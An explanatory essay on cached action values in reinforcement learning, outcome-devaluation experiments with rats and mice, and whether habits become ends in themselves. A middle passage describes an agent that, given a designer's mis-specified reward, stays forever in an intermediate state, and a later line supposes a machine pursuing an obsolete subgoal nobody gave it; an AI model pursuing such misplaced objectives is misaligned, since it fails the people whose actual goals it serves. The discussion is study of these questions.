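# Cached action values, outcome devaluation, and whether habits acquire ends of their own

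## Final ends, means, and two ways of choosing an action

Animals, people and some machines learn from experience which actions bring rewards, and they sometimes keep repeating an action after the rewards have stopped. Psychologists have studied this mostly with rats and levers. Over a couple of weeks, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings sugar pellets. The experimenters then take the lever away, let the rat eat the pellets freely, and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat refuses the sugar. Yet when the lever comes back, the rat presses it much as before, although the lever now delivers nothing and the rat would not eat the pellets if they came. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, report this pattern for rats with long training, but rats with moderate training press much less.

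The rat's persistent pressing is consistent with two obvious explanations. The rat may now want to press the lever for its own sake, though it first pressed to get sugar. Or it may want nothing new, and be acting on an estimate of what pressing brings that was accurate last week and is wrong today.

A sceptic may reply that the rat need not want anything here. On the simplest philosophical theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a standard objection, which is that this theory implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter. Defenders commonly amend the theory so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Pressing alone is weak evidence that a rat wants the lever down in this amended sense, because a rat that did would also try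 any other way it knew of getting the lever down if its usual way failed.

### Ends and means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she simply likes vegetables better, eating them is a *final end* for her, something she wants for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. If she dislikes the taste but eats them to be healthy, eating them is an *instrumental end*, something she wants because she expects it to bring about something else she wants. Her choice looks the same in both cases until circumstances change. A healthy ice cream, for example, would delight Alice if she has a sweet tooth and eats vegetables for her health, but would not interest her if she likes vegetables better.

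A person can want the same thing both as a final end and as a means to something else. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. This possibility complicates the rat's case. If pressing had become partly a final end while remaining partly a way to get sugar, spoiling the sugar would reduce the pressing without stopping it, and a partial decline would be hard to interpret.

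A final end also doesn't have to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses the value that a thing has "in itself", which many philosophers treat as basic to ethics. Whether an agent wants something for its own sake is a separate question, about the agent. One can ask whether a rat wants to press a lever for its own sake without supposing that lever-pressing has intrinsic value (presumably it has none).

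Philosophers who treat desires as causes that science can investigate mostly agree on where instrumental ends come from. A rational person who wants good health and comes to believe that vegetables promote it will come to want vegetables. She will want them more the more she cares about health and the more useful she thinks vegetables are. A purely instrumental want should therefore fade when the end behind it loses its appeal, as her want for vegetables would if she stopped caring about health. The rat keeps pressing the lever after it has stopped wanting sugar, so it isn't acting on an instrumental end that it derives afresh from a present desire for sugar. How anyone acquires a new final end is far more disputed.

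### Reward, value and policy

We can describe the rat's case more exactly with terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards by trial and error. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a person, or a program. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The *action value* is the total future reward the agent can expect from taking an action in a given state, with later reward counting for less. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

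In the rat's case, standing at the lever is one state and standing at a tray with a pellet in it is another. Pressing the lever yields a reward of zero, or slightly less because it takes effort. Suppose eating the pellet yields a reward of 10. Pressing still has a value close to 10, because it leads to the pellet. A sensible policy for a hungry rat is to press at the lever and eat at the tray.

Reward and value correspond roughly to ends and means. Marklund and colleagues use reward for what a person wants for its own sake, and value for what the person anticipates. Eating vegetables that one dislikes has a negative reward and a high value, which is characteristic of an instrumental end.

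The translation has limits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words, which need something outside themselves to refer to. A reward of 7 has meaning only as part of a scheme that ranks some ways of behaving above others. Doubling every reward in the rat's world would double every value and leave the best policy unchanged. Abel and Ho also cite a theorem that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the current state. An informal example is a person who wants the same drink at breakfast and supper and does not mind which. If the state at supper includes no record of breakfast, a reward that favours tea at supper favours it even after coffee at breakfast.

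### Looking up a number and working out consequences

An agent can arrive at its action values in two ways. A *model-based agent*, or planner, has a model of what follows from each action and what each result is worth. It works through the probable consequences of its options and takes the option whose consequences are currently worth the most. A *model-free agent* predicts no specific consequences. In the version that matters most here, it stores one number for each action in each state, adjusts that number a little whenever the action turns out better or worse than expected, and picks the action with the highest number. This number is a *cached value*. It summarises how well the action has done, with no record of which outcome made it do well. A cached value that no longer matches what the action would now bring is a *stale value*.

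Drummond and Niv illustrate the contrast with the journey home from work. Someone who has just moved house can easily plan a new route, but may turn towards the old address when deep in conversation or listening to the radio.

Suppose a driver hears on the radio that a road is closed. If she is planning, she changes one fact in her model, and every route that used the road drops in value at once. If she is relying on cached values, she has only totals, such as an 8 for turning left at the lights, which sums up everything that used to follow from that turn. She cannot subtract the closed road's share because she never stored it separately, so the news does not change the 8. It comes down only after she turns left and meets the barrier, perhaps several times.

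Planning takes time and attention that the agent may need elsewhere, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each further step. An agent that searches only some of them risks a wrong answer, and Drummond and Niv point out that small errors in the model accumulate with every simulated step. Looking up a cached value takes almost no effort, but the values become accurate only after a long run of trial and error, and they become unreliable when the world changes abruptly. In a stable world, after enough practice, a cached value is as good a guide as a plan. Chess players use both methods. In the middle of a game they rarely calculate far ahead and rely on general knowledge of which positions are favourable, such as those that control the centre, while near the end they work through all the relevant replies.

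The two methods can also work together. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a commuter who checks the traffic report out of habit before leaving work, then uses it to plan the route. "Model-free" and "model-based" therefore describe ways of choosing, and one rat may use both within a minute. Drummond and Niv think it likely that brains also choose by recalling a particular past episode and repeating what worked, which would suit an agent with little experience of a task.

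A planner needs to represent the outcome as a kind of thing, separate from how much the agent currently wants it, and a store of cached values has no such representation. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) make this the central difference between goal-directed and habitual action in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*. A goal-directed animal can distinguish quenching thirst from satisfying hunger, even where the two are equally rewarding. In habitual action, they argue, outcomes serve only as reinforcers, events that strengthen the tendency to act. This is why a planning rat can stop pressing at once. It has learned that the lever brings sugar and, separately, that sugar is now disgusting, and it can combine the two without pressing again. A rat that has only a high value stored for pressing the lever has no representation of sugar to combine with its new distaste. Abel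 and Ho regard this capacity to combine existing knowledge with new knowledge as perhaps the defining mark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch.

Many theorists identify habit with model-free choice and goal-directed action with planning. This is a hypothesis about how brains work. Psychologists define their terms by behaviour, and computer scientists define theirs by the method of calculation, so the two classifications might not match.

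### Reward signal, stored value and outcome

The word "reward" is confusing because people use it for the sugar pellet, for the signal that the pellet produces, and sometimes for the value that the agent has learned to expect. The *outcome* is the thing in the world, here the pellet. The *reward signal* is the number that a program receives, or some activity in an animal's brain, when the agent meets the outcome. The *cached value* is what earlier reward signals have left in memory. In the persistent rat, the pellet is chemically unchanged, but the signal that eating it would now produce has gone from positive to negative. The cached value of pressing remains high because the rat has not yet pressed and been disappointed often enough to lower it.

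The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent that plans with foresight is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. When a rat plans how to get sugar, its goal is the sugar, and the reward signal taught it to pursue that goal. Someone who confuses the outcome with the signal will mistakenly conclude that every reinforcement learner is after the signal.

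Confusing value with reward does a different kind of damage, which Marklund and colleagues demonstrate in a small imaginary world. An agent starts in a waiting state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. From there it can reach a middle state with a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to waiting. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps, each loop yields 99 in 102 steps, a little under 1 per step. But the agent's designer might see people heading for the middle state, mistake it for something they want in itself, and assign it a reward of 5. Staying there would then appear to yield 5 per step, while the loop would appear to yield only 105 in 102 steps. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward would stay in the middle state permanently, and its true reward would be −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world. Marklund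 and colleagues prove that in this world any fixed degree of mixing value into reward, however slight, has the same effect once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

That agent resembles the rat at the lever, since both are stuck pursuing a means. But nothing that happens to the agent where it is will change its behavior, because it receives reward for being there. The rat receives nothing for pressing, so the cached value of pressing will fall if it continues long enough.

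How an agent chooses also affects what we can say it wants. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. If a stale value is a final end, then the rat wants to press the lever, the driver wants to some degree to go to the old house, and a machine that keeps pursuing an obsolete subgoal has acquired a goal that nobody gave it. If a stale value is instead a mistake, all three are failing to get what they want, and helping them continue does not benefit them.

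## How a cached action value is learned, goes out of date and is corrected

An agent that acts on cached values must first learn them, and a standard way to do so is to correct a guess slightly after every action. For example, an agent at a lever can press it or rest. Resting gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the trial. Pressing gives no reward but brings food. The agent's only option is then to eat the food, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial.

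### The temporal-difference rule

After each action the agent adjusts the one number it holds for taking that action in that state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s,a) is the stored value for that pair. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the stored value. The reward that followed the action is r, and s′ is the state the agent reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in s′, or zero if the trial is over. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the stored value moves. In the example, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

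The first two terms in the brackets add up to a new estimate of the action's value, made one step later, when the agent knows a little more. Subtracting the stored value from this estimate gives the reward prediction error. A positive error raises the stored value and a negative error lowers it. With α at 0.1, the agent keeps nine tenths of the stored value and adds one tenth of the new estimate. The name "temporal-difference" refers to this comparison of estimates from successive moments. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) credit this version of the rule, called Q-learning, to Watkins (1989).

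Suppose the agent already knows that resting is worth 0.2 but starts with zeros for pressing and eating. Its first press brings food, but pressing itself gives no reward and the value of eating is still zero, so the error is zero and pressing stays at 0. Eating then gives a reward of 1, and the value of eating rises to 0.1. On the second press the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which raises the value of pressing to 0.009. Pressing overtakes resting on the ninth round and reaches 0.87 after fifty rounds and 0.900 after a hundred. An agent that always chose the action with the higher value would start by resting and never press. The agent therefore has to press occasionally until pressing has the higher value, and after that it can always choose the higher-valued action.

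The idea that learning needs an error is older than the rule. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018), in *Does the Dopaminergic Error Signal Act Like a Cached-Value Prediction Error?*, trace it to mathematical models of the 1950s, in which each step of learning was proportional to the gap between an animal's present tendency to respond and the highest tendency that the reward could support. Kamin's experiments of 1969 then showed that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for learning. Animals that had already learned that one cue predicted the outcome learned little about a second cue added to the first, because the outcome no longer surprised them. The agent at the lever likewise learns nothing further from the food once it values pressing at 0.9, because a press that brings food then produces no error.

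### What the stored number leaves out

The value 0.9 does not record that the reward was food. The agent would store the same number if pressing had led to water worth 1, or if it had immediately given a reward of 0.9 with nothing after it. The agent also cannot recover its history from the number, because each update blends the latest result with all the earlier ones. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call this kind of storage "caching" and describe such values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

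The reward r is 0 on every press, so the value of pressing comes entirely from the value of eating, which enters the rule where a reward would. Reaching the food therefore affects the learned value of pressing just as a reward of 0.9 would. Computer scientists call this use of one estimate to build another *bootstrapping*, and psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals *conditioned reinforcement*.

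An agent can learn a long sequence of actions without bootstrapping if it waits until the end and credits each action with all the reward that followed. Immediate reward alone is not enough. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* considers an animal that must perform a chain of correct actions, each with a small cost, to reach a reward at the end. An animal that learned only from immediate reward would master the last action, but it would value every earlier correct action at minus its cost, the same as the wrong ones. But if the state just before the reward becomes rewarding in itself, the action that leads there gains value, then the action before that, and so on back to the start.

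Sutton and Barto give an example in which one state takes its value from the next. An observer has seen state A once. It led to state B with no reward, and B gave no reward that time either. Across all its appearances, though, B gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Based only on the rewards that followed A, its value would be 0. The temporal-difference rule, applied repeatedly to the same records until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because that is the value of B. This is the better forecast if what happens at B does not depend on which state came before it.

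A value borrowed from a later state also fades when that state loses its own value. Sutton and Barto simulate an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food and then repeatedly meets a light followed by the tone, with no food. The light gains value at first, although food has never followed it. But the animal also learns from these trials that the tone no longer brings food, so the tone loses value, and after a while the light does too. Real animals show the same rise and fall. The stand-in reward in the temporal-difference rule therefore differs from the error that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which a designer writes the value of a means into the reward itself. The agent in their example would go on collecting that reward forever, whereas the agent at the lever collects 0.9 for reaching food only as long as it values eating at 1.

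### When eating turns bad

Now suppose that eating the food makes the agent ill, so that eating is worth −1. The agent learns this away from the lever, by eating food it did not have to press for, until its stored value for eating is also −1. Experimenters do much the same with rats.

A planner with this knowledge works out that pressing leads to food, that the food must be eaten, and that eating is worth −1. Pressing is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Resting is worth 0.2, so the planner rests without pressing again.

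The agent with cached values looks up 0.9 for pressing and 0.2 for resting, and presses. It also holds the new value of −1 for eating, which is inconsistent with 0.9 for pressing under its own rule. But the rule changes only the entry for the action the agent has just taken, so the new value of eating does not affect the old value of pressing until the agent presses again. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) make the general point in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* that Q-learning can update values only along paths the agent has travelled.

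Planning can also lead an agent to choose an option it has never preferred. Sutton and Barto imagine a rat in a maze with two turns. Going left then right leads to a box worth 4, and the next best route, right then right, leads to a box worth 3. Someone then places the rat directly in the box that was worth 4, where the reward is now only 1. If the rat plans, it will turn right twice on its next run, although it has had no new experience at either turn. A rat that relies on cached values will go left as before.

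The table shows the value the agent holds for pressing the lever in four cases, which differ in what the presses bring.

| Presses since the change | Nothing comes | Food comes, value of eating already relearned | Food comes, value of eating not yet relearned | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
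| 5 | 0.53 | 0.16 (stops) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.21 | | 0.15 (stops) | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.19 (stops) | | | 0.90 |

If the lever delivers nothing and each press simply ends the trial, the new estimate is always 0, so each press lowers the stored value by 10%. After fourteen presses it is 0.206, still just above the value of resting. The fifteenth press lowers it to 0.185, and the agent stops pressing.

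If the lever still delivers food and the agent already values eating at −1, it stops after the fifth press. The new estimate is −0.9, so the first error is −1.8, twice as large as in the other case, and the stored value falls to 0.72, 0.558, 0.412, 0.281 and 0.163. This assumes that eating is the only thing the agent can do with the food. If it could leave the food alone without penalty, the highest value in that state and the new estimate would both be 0, and it would again take fifteen presses to stop.

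The third case is an agent that has not eaten the food elsewhere and discovers by pressing that it is bad. Its first press after the change leaves the value of pressing the same, because the agent still values eating at 1. When it then eats, only the value of eating falls. The value of pressing starts to fall on the second round, by a small amount, and the agent presses fourteen times before it stops. Daw and colleagues note the same delay when they compare the two ways of choosing. A planner can use any piece of experience immediately to value every action it bears on, while bootstrapping carries the effect back one step at a time.

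These counts depend on the numbers chosen and are not predictions about rats. With α at 0.5, three empty presses would be enough, and with α at 0.01 it would take 150. But where rewards come and go by chance, a high learning rate makes the stored value jump about with the latest result. The counts also depend on what follows an empty press. Suppose the trial continues and the agent is still at the lever with the same two options. The highest value in the next state is then the value of pressing itself, so the new estimate is nine tenths of the out-of-date value. The first empty press lowers the stored value only from 0.9 to 0.891, and the agent stops at the 150th press instead of the fifteenth. Because an out-of-date value can feed into its own update in this way, it can last a long time, though not indefinitely.

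The agent can also stop pressing the lever while its cached value for pressing is still wrong. It stops as soon as pressing looks worse than resting, and from then on it has no more experience of pressing to learn from. After bad food the cached value of pressing stays at 0.163, although the true value is −0.9. If the reward for resting later fell to 0.1, the agent would discover this within a few rests and go back to pressing for food that makes it ill. Sutton and Barto explain that Q-learning arrives at the correct values in an unchanging environment, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that always chooses the action with the higher cached value does not meet this condition.

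### Correction away from the lever

The stored value can also fall without any real presses. In DYNA, a design Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent acts on cached values but also has a model of the world, which it uses to train the cache when idle. It recalls a state and an action, simulates what would follow, and applies the temporal-difference rule as if the result had really happened. Five simulated presses, each followed by food whose eating is worth −1, would lower the stored value of pressing to 0.163. Back at the lever, the agent would rest immediately. An observer would think it was planning, although it only compared two cached values when it chose.

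Gershman and colleagues looked for this kind of cooperation in people. Participants chose between two pictures, A and B, each leading to a different second screen. They first learned which picture led where, and then earned money for choices on the first screen alone, where A paid more. Next they earned money for choices on the second screens alone, and the screen that followed B paid much more. Finally they chose between A and B again, for the first screen's payment only. A plain Q-learner should stay with A, because it has never gone from B to the rich screen and been paid there. A plain planner should also stay with A, because only the immediate payment counts. In DYNA, replay during the third stage would have raised the value of B. Participants did shift towards B, and those who had to do a demanding second task shifted less, as expected if replay takes mental effort. Gershman and colleagues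 concede that other versions of the two simpler accounts could probably reproduce these results.

Replay helps only if what the agent replays is up to date. Many artificial learners store past experiences and train on samples from them. An agent that kept sampling old presses that ended in good food would push the value of pressing back up. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) list such outdated records among the reasons learners fail in a changing world, and propose that the agent should forget. At every step, their method picks states at random and moves the action values in them slightly towards a neutral baseline, usually zero, whether or not the agent has visited those states recently. Any value the agent never refreshes eventually reaches the baseline. Störck and colleagues took the idea from models of rodents' choices, in which the values fade for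 actions the animal does not take.

Decay towards a baseline improves the estimate only if the baseline is nearer the truth than the stored value. Störck and colleagues prove that, for their bound on the error, it is best to forget completely when the baseline is nearer and not at all when the stored value is nearer. After the food turns bad, a baseline of zero is wrong about pressing by 0.9 and the stored value is wrong by 1.8, so forgetting improves the estimate. But it may not change what the agent does. If the values of pressing and resting fade towards zero at the same rate, pressing stays ahead, because shrinking 0.9 and 0.2 by the same proportion leaves the first larger. For fading to change the agent's choice, the agent has to keep refreshing its estimate of resting. Adding the decay improved on the original algorithm in all six simulated tasks tested, each of which changed during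 training. In one, a car had to drive up a hill as its engine lost power.

### When learning is switched off

The last column of the table shows an agent with α set to 0. An empty press still produces an error of −0.9, but the agent multiplies the error by zero, so its value for pressing stays at 0.9 however many times it presses. That value was accurate when learning stopped, and it went out of date because the food changed. Switching off learning only prevents the correction. A planner with a frozen model would have the same problem, because if it could not learn that eating is now worth −1, it would go on computing 0.9 for pressing.

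Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, observe that reinforcement learners usually train in advance and then run with their policies fixed. Their examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and systems that have flown stratospheric balloons. They argue that fixing the policy only postpones the problem, because the world keeps changing and someone eventually has to retrain the agent. They accept that a fixed policy is enough when there is nothing left to learn, as with the program that solved checkers.

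Two of their cases are agents that kept learning in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type, collects their responses and updates its policy every one and a half to two hours. It came to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and revises its value estimates as the results come in. Lyft estimated that the system increased revenue by more than $30 million a year. Its engineers also remarked that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself, which partly explains why so few companies let their systems do it.

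### Storing preferences instead of values

A model-free agent can store a *preference* for each action instead of a value. The preference is a number that determines only how likely the agent is to take that action. A common formula makes the probability of pressing equal to e^h(press) / (e^h(press) + e^h(rest)), where h is the preference and e is about 2.718. If the preferences are 2 for pressing and −2 for resting, the agent presses about 98 times in 100. Adding 10 to both preferences would not change how often it presses. So the 2, unlike the 0.9, is not an estimate of how much reward pressing will bring, and no later event could show that it was too high.

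Preferences also respond differently to long training. The cached value of pressing levels off at 0.9, so an agent trained for a thousand rounds stops pressing after the same fifteen unrewarded presses as one trained for a hundred. Preferences have no such ceiling, and Sutton and Barto explain that when one action is best, learning keeps pushing its preference further above the others. This difference matters for explaining why long training makes rats persist.

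*Policy-gradient* methods learn preferences directly. In the simplest, REINFORCE, the agent finishes a trial, adds up the discounted reward that followed each action, and makes the action more likely in proportion to that total. *Actor-critic* methods store the preferences in an actor and add a critic, which estimates how good each state is. The critic's reward prediction error adjusts both its own estimate and the actor's preferences.

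Devaluation works differently in such agents. For example, an actor-critic agent might have preferences of 2 for pressing the lever and −2 for resting, with a critic that values standing at the lever at about 0.89. If the lever stops delivering, the first empty press produces an error of about −0.89. But the formula scales each change in the preference for pressing by the probability of resting, which is only 0.018, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the preference falls by less than 0.002. Meanwhile, the critic's estimate falls by 10% with every empty press. After fifty empty presses, the estimate is close to zero, another empty press produces almost no error, and the actor still presses about 98 times in 100. The agent shifts toward resting only when it happens to rest and receives 0.2, which is more than the critic's estimate. Plain REINFORCE learns nothing from an empty press, because the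 total reward that followed is zero.

Some psychologists and neuroscientists have a different reason for preferring policy-gradient models of animal behaviour. They doubt that brains represent action values, and the models appear to do without them. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient agents need values to learn, though not to act. To make an action more or less likely, the agent must know how successful it was, and the measure of success is the total discounted reward that follows, which is what an action value is. REINFORCE estimates it from a single trial. The agent can use the immediate reward instead only in tasks where a choice does not affect later rewards. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such tasks in the laboratory has misled people on this point. In the lever example, the immediate reward for pressing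 is always 0, so an agent that learned from this alone would never have come to prefer pressing.

Fox and Loewenstein call the values in a policy-gradient agent "volatile" because the agent computes them, uses them to adjust its stored policy and then discards them. An agent that stores action values instead works out its policy from them each time it acts. Both kinds of agent evaluate what they do and improve on it, but the agent that stores values can learn after every step, while the basic policy-gradient agent has to remember the whole trial. Fox and Loewenstein allow that some variants keep a running trace of past actions instead of computing values directly, though a simple calculation would recover the values from the trace.

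Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, similarly distinguishes using value when deciding from using it only when learning. He adds that even a finished policy carries information about value, because it picks out the actions that maximise expected reward. This second claim is weaker. A policy of pressing does not record how much better pressing was than resting, and once the food has turned bad, it no longer picks out the best action. The argument about learning seems hard to reject for any agent whose task is to maximise total discounted reward, since that task defines value. As Fox and Loewenstein point out, animals may not have that task. If they discount the future in some other way, or care about risk as well as the average, value in this sense may not exist for them.

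The argument does not require the values to outlast the learning, however. Suppose a policy-gradient agent learns to press for good food, discards its value estimates as it goes, and then has its learning switched off. When the food turns bad, it will press as persistently as the agent that stores a value of 0.9, but it will have no stored estimate that is now false. Its tendency to press is left over from estimates that were correct when it made them.

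## Outcome devaluation experiments in rats and mice

The agents in the lever example were easy to tell apart because we could see their stored values, but nobody can read a rat's. While the food is good, a rat that plans and a rat that looks up a cached value press the lever alike. Psychologists therefore use a procedure called *outcome devaluation*, in which they reduce the food's value after training and see whether the pressing changes. They call an action that declines *goal-directed*, and a learned action that persists anyway a *habit*. Some of the animal results fit badly with the hypothesis that habits in this sense come from cached values.

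### How the test works

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, first reported the effect. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind free, regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. When the lever returned but no longer delivered food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls in both experiments. This result counts against the older view that a reward merely strengthens the tendency to press and leaves the rat with no record of what it earned, because on that view it would not have mattered which food the rats had an aversion to.

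Experimenters usually devalue the food while the lever is out of reach, because a rat that pressed, ate and then fell ill could learn to avoid the act of pressing, as the cached-value agent did when its presses brought bad food. If the rat instead eats the pellets and falls ill in its home cage, it has no new experience of pressing. If it then presses less, it must be using its new distaste for the food to decide whether to press, as a planner would.

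The lever delivers nothing during the test for the same reason. If the pellets kept coming, a rat with a high cached value could press, get the disgusting food and correct the value within minutes, and it would look like a planner. Psychologists call an unrewarded test an *extinction test*. All the rats press less and less during the test as they find that nothing comes, so experimenters keep it short, between three and thirty minutes in the studies here, and compare devalued animals with controls rather than looking for a complete stop.

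Some experimenters add a rewarded phase after the unrewarded test. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* (2013), pressing earned rats nothing for five minutes and then earned the food again for 25 minutes. A rat that keeps pressing through the unrewarded minutes but slows down once the food returns has lost its appetite for the food, but did not act on that loss until pressing earned the food again.

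The free food in Adams and Dickinson's design also controls for the general effects of illness. Illness can make a rat sluggish or wary of all food, so it might press less even if it did not know what pressing earned. The control rats had also been ill, but after eating the free food. If illness alone reduced pressing, both groups would have pressed equally little. Adams and Dickinson's later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

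Another control gives all the rats the same food and varies only when they eat it relative to the injection. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) gave all their rats the same injections of lithium chloride. The "paired" rats ate for ten minutes just before each injection. The "unpaired" rats were injected on a day without the food and ate it the next day, with no injection. After two rounds, the researchers put the food in the tray of the test chamber, where the paired rats ate much less of it than the unpaired rats. This check matters because an aversion learned in the home cage might not carry over to the chamber where the rat presses the lever.

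Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants just before the test. This reduces the animal's appetite for that food most, but also its appetite for food in general. As a control, experimenters fill the same animal with a different food on another day, so each animal provides its own comparison. The devaluation wears off within hours. The comparison is only fair if the two foods are equally filling. Vandaele and colleagues found that their rats took in more calories from pellets than from sugar water, so they ran an extra experiment with an unsweetened maltodextrin solution that had as many calories as the sugar water.

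In a typical positive result, the devalued animals press less but don't stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, presents this as a puzzle. If pressing is a habit, it is odd that devaluation affects it, and if it is goal-directed, it is odd that the rat presses for food it won't eat. He answers that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can guide the same action at once. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, are more cautious about attributing the remaining pressing to habit. A rat may be checking whether the lever still gives nothing, and its aversion is often incomplete, since it can refuse the food before it has learned to dislike it thoroughly. Some of what looks like habit may be goal-directed pressing by a rat that only mildly dislikes the food.

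### Long training and the schedule of reward

In 1982, Adams followed up the first experiments with five more on the amount of training. Rats with limited training pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats with extended training did not. This result is the main reason for thinking that *overtraining*, which is training that continues long after the animal has learned the action, turns actions into habits.

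The rule by which pressing earns food also matters. On a *ratio schedule*, every press has the same chance of producing food, say one in 20, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an *interval schedule*, a timer makes a reward available after an unpredictable wait, averaging perhaps a minute, and the next press collects it. Presses during the wait earn nothing. If rats press at random moments, one that presses 60 times a minute collects a reward about every 61 seconds, and one that presses ten times a minute collects one about every 66 seconds. The slower rat gets about 92 per cent as much food with a sixth of the presses, whereas on the ratio schedule it would get a sixth as much.

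In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing more in rats trained on ratio schedules than in rats trained on interval schedules. In 1985 Dickinson proposed a single explanation for this finding and the effect of overtraining. He argued that pressing becomes habitual when the animal does not experience its earnings rising and falling with its effort. A rat that is still learning varies its rate of pressing and sees the consequences, but a practised rat presses steadily and no longer sees what happens when it presses less. An interval schedule makes the link between effort and earnings weak from the start. On this account, the number of presses does not matter in itself, and a short training that hides the link should also produce a habit.

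Commonly used versions of the two schedules also differ in how often they deliver rewards. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* (2023) compared them in hungry mice. Nine mice on the interval schedule pressed 3.4 times a minute and earned 0.67 rewards a minute, about one for every five presses. Ten mice on the ratio schedule pressed 2.2 times a minute and earned 0.12 rewards a minute, about one for every 18 presses. The interval mice therefore had far more experience of the reward, and any difference after devaluation could come from that instead of from the link between effort and earnings.

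In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed notes that rats on interval schedules with frequent rewards respond to devaluation, so he thinks the weak link is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Animals press in bursts, and he proposes that on every schedule, starting a burst is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed. Ratio schedules produce more presses per burst, so devaluation would reduce pressing more on those schedules. The proposal would also explain why rats press less after devaluation but don't stop. Reed's own experiments were on people, and he knew of no earlier study in any species that had looked at the effect of devaluation on bursts.

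### When the devalued food keeps coming

In the 1983 study, delivering the devalued food during the test did not significantly reduce lever pressing in the interval-trained rats. This fits poorly with the cached-value account, because receiving disgusting food should correct a cached value faster than receiving nothing. In the lever example, the agent that already disliked the food stopped after five presses when it received the food and after fifteen when it received nothing.

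Several defences of the account are possible. A rat on an interval schedule gets food after only a few of its presses, so it has few chances to learn that the food is bad. It could also leave the pellets in the tray, and an ignored pellet is no worse than no pellet. Its learning rate may be low after long experience of a stable world. And a small experiment may fail to detect a real difference. But these defences make the account harder to refute, because they allow a habit to persist despite the feedback that is supposed to correct it.

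Other accounts predict the result more naturally. If a habit is a bare link between a situation and a movement, rewards strengthen the link, but the rat stores no prediction that a bad pellet could prove wrong. The spoiled food would stop strengthening the link and need not weaken it much. An actor-critic agent comes close to this, because if it already presses almost every time, an unrewarded press barely changes its preference. If the rats have either kind of habit, it leaves them with no false belief about what pressing will bring, and "stale value" would be the wrong description of them, even if it were right for the agent that stores the value 0.9.

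### Rats that stay sensitive and rats that start insensitive

Long training does not always produce habits. Eder and Dignath describe a classic experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, who trained rats extensively to perform two actions, each for a different food. The researchers then paired one of the foods with a toxin and let the rats perform either action without reward. The rats performed the action that had earned the poisoned food less often than the other. They still performed it sometimes, which some researchers took as a sign of habit, but they clearly remembered which action had produced which food.

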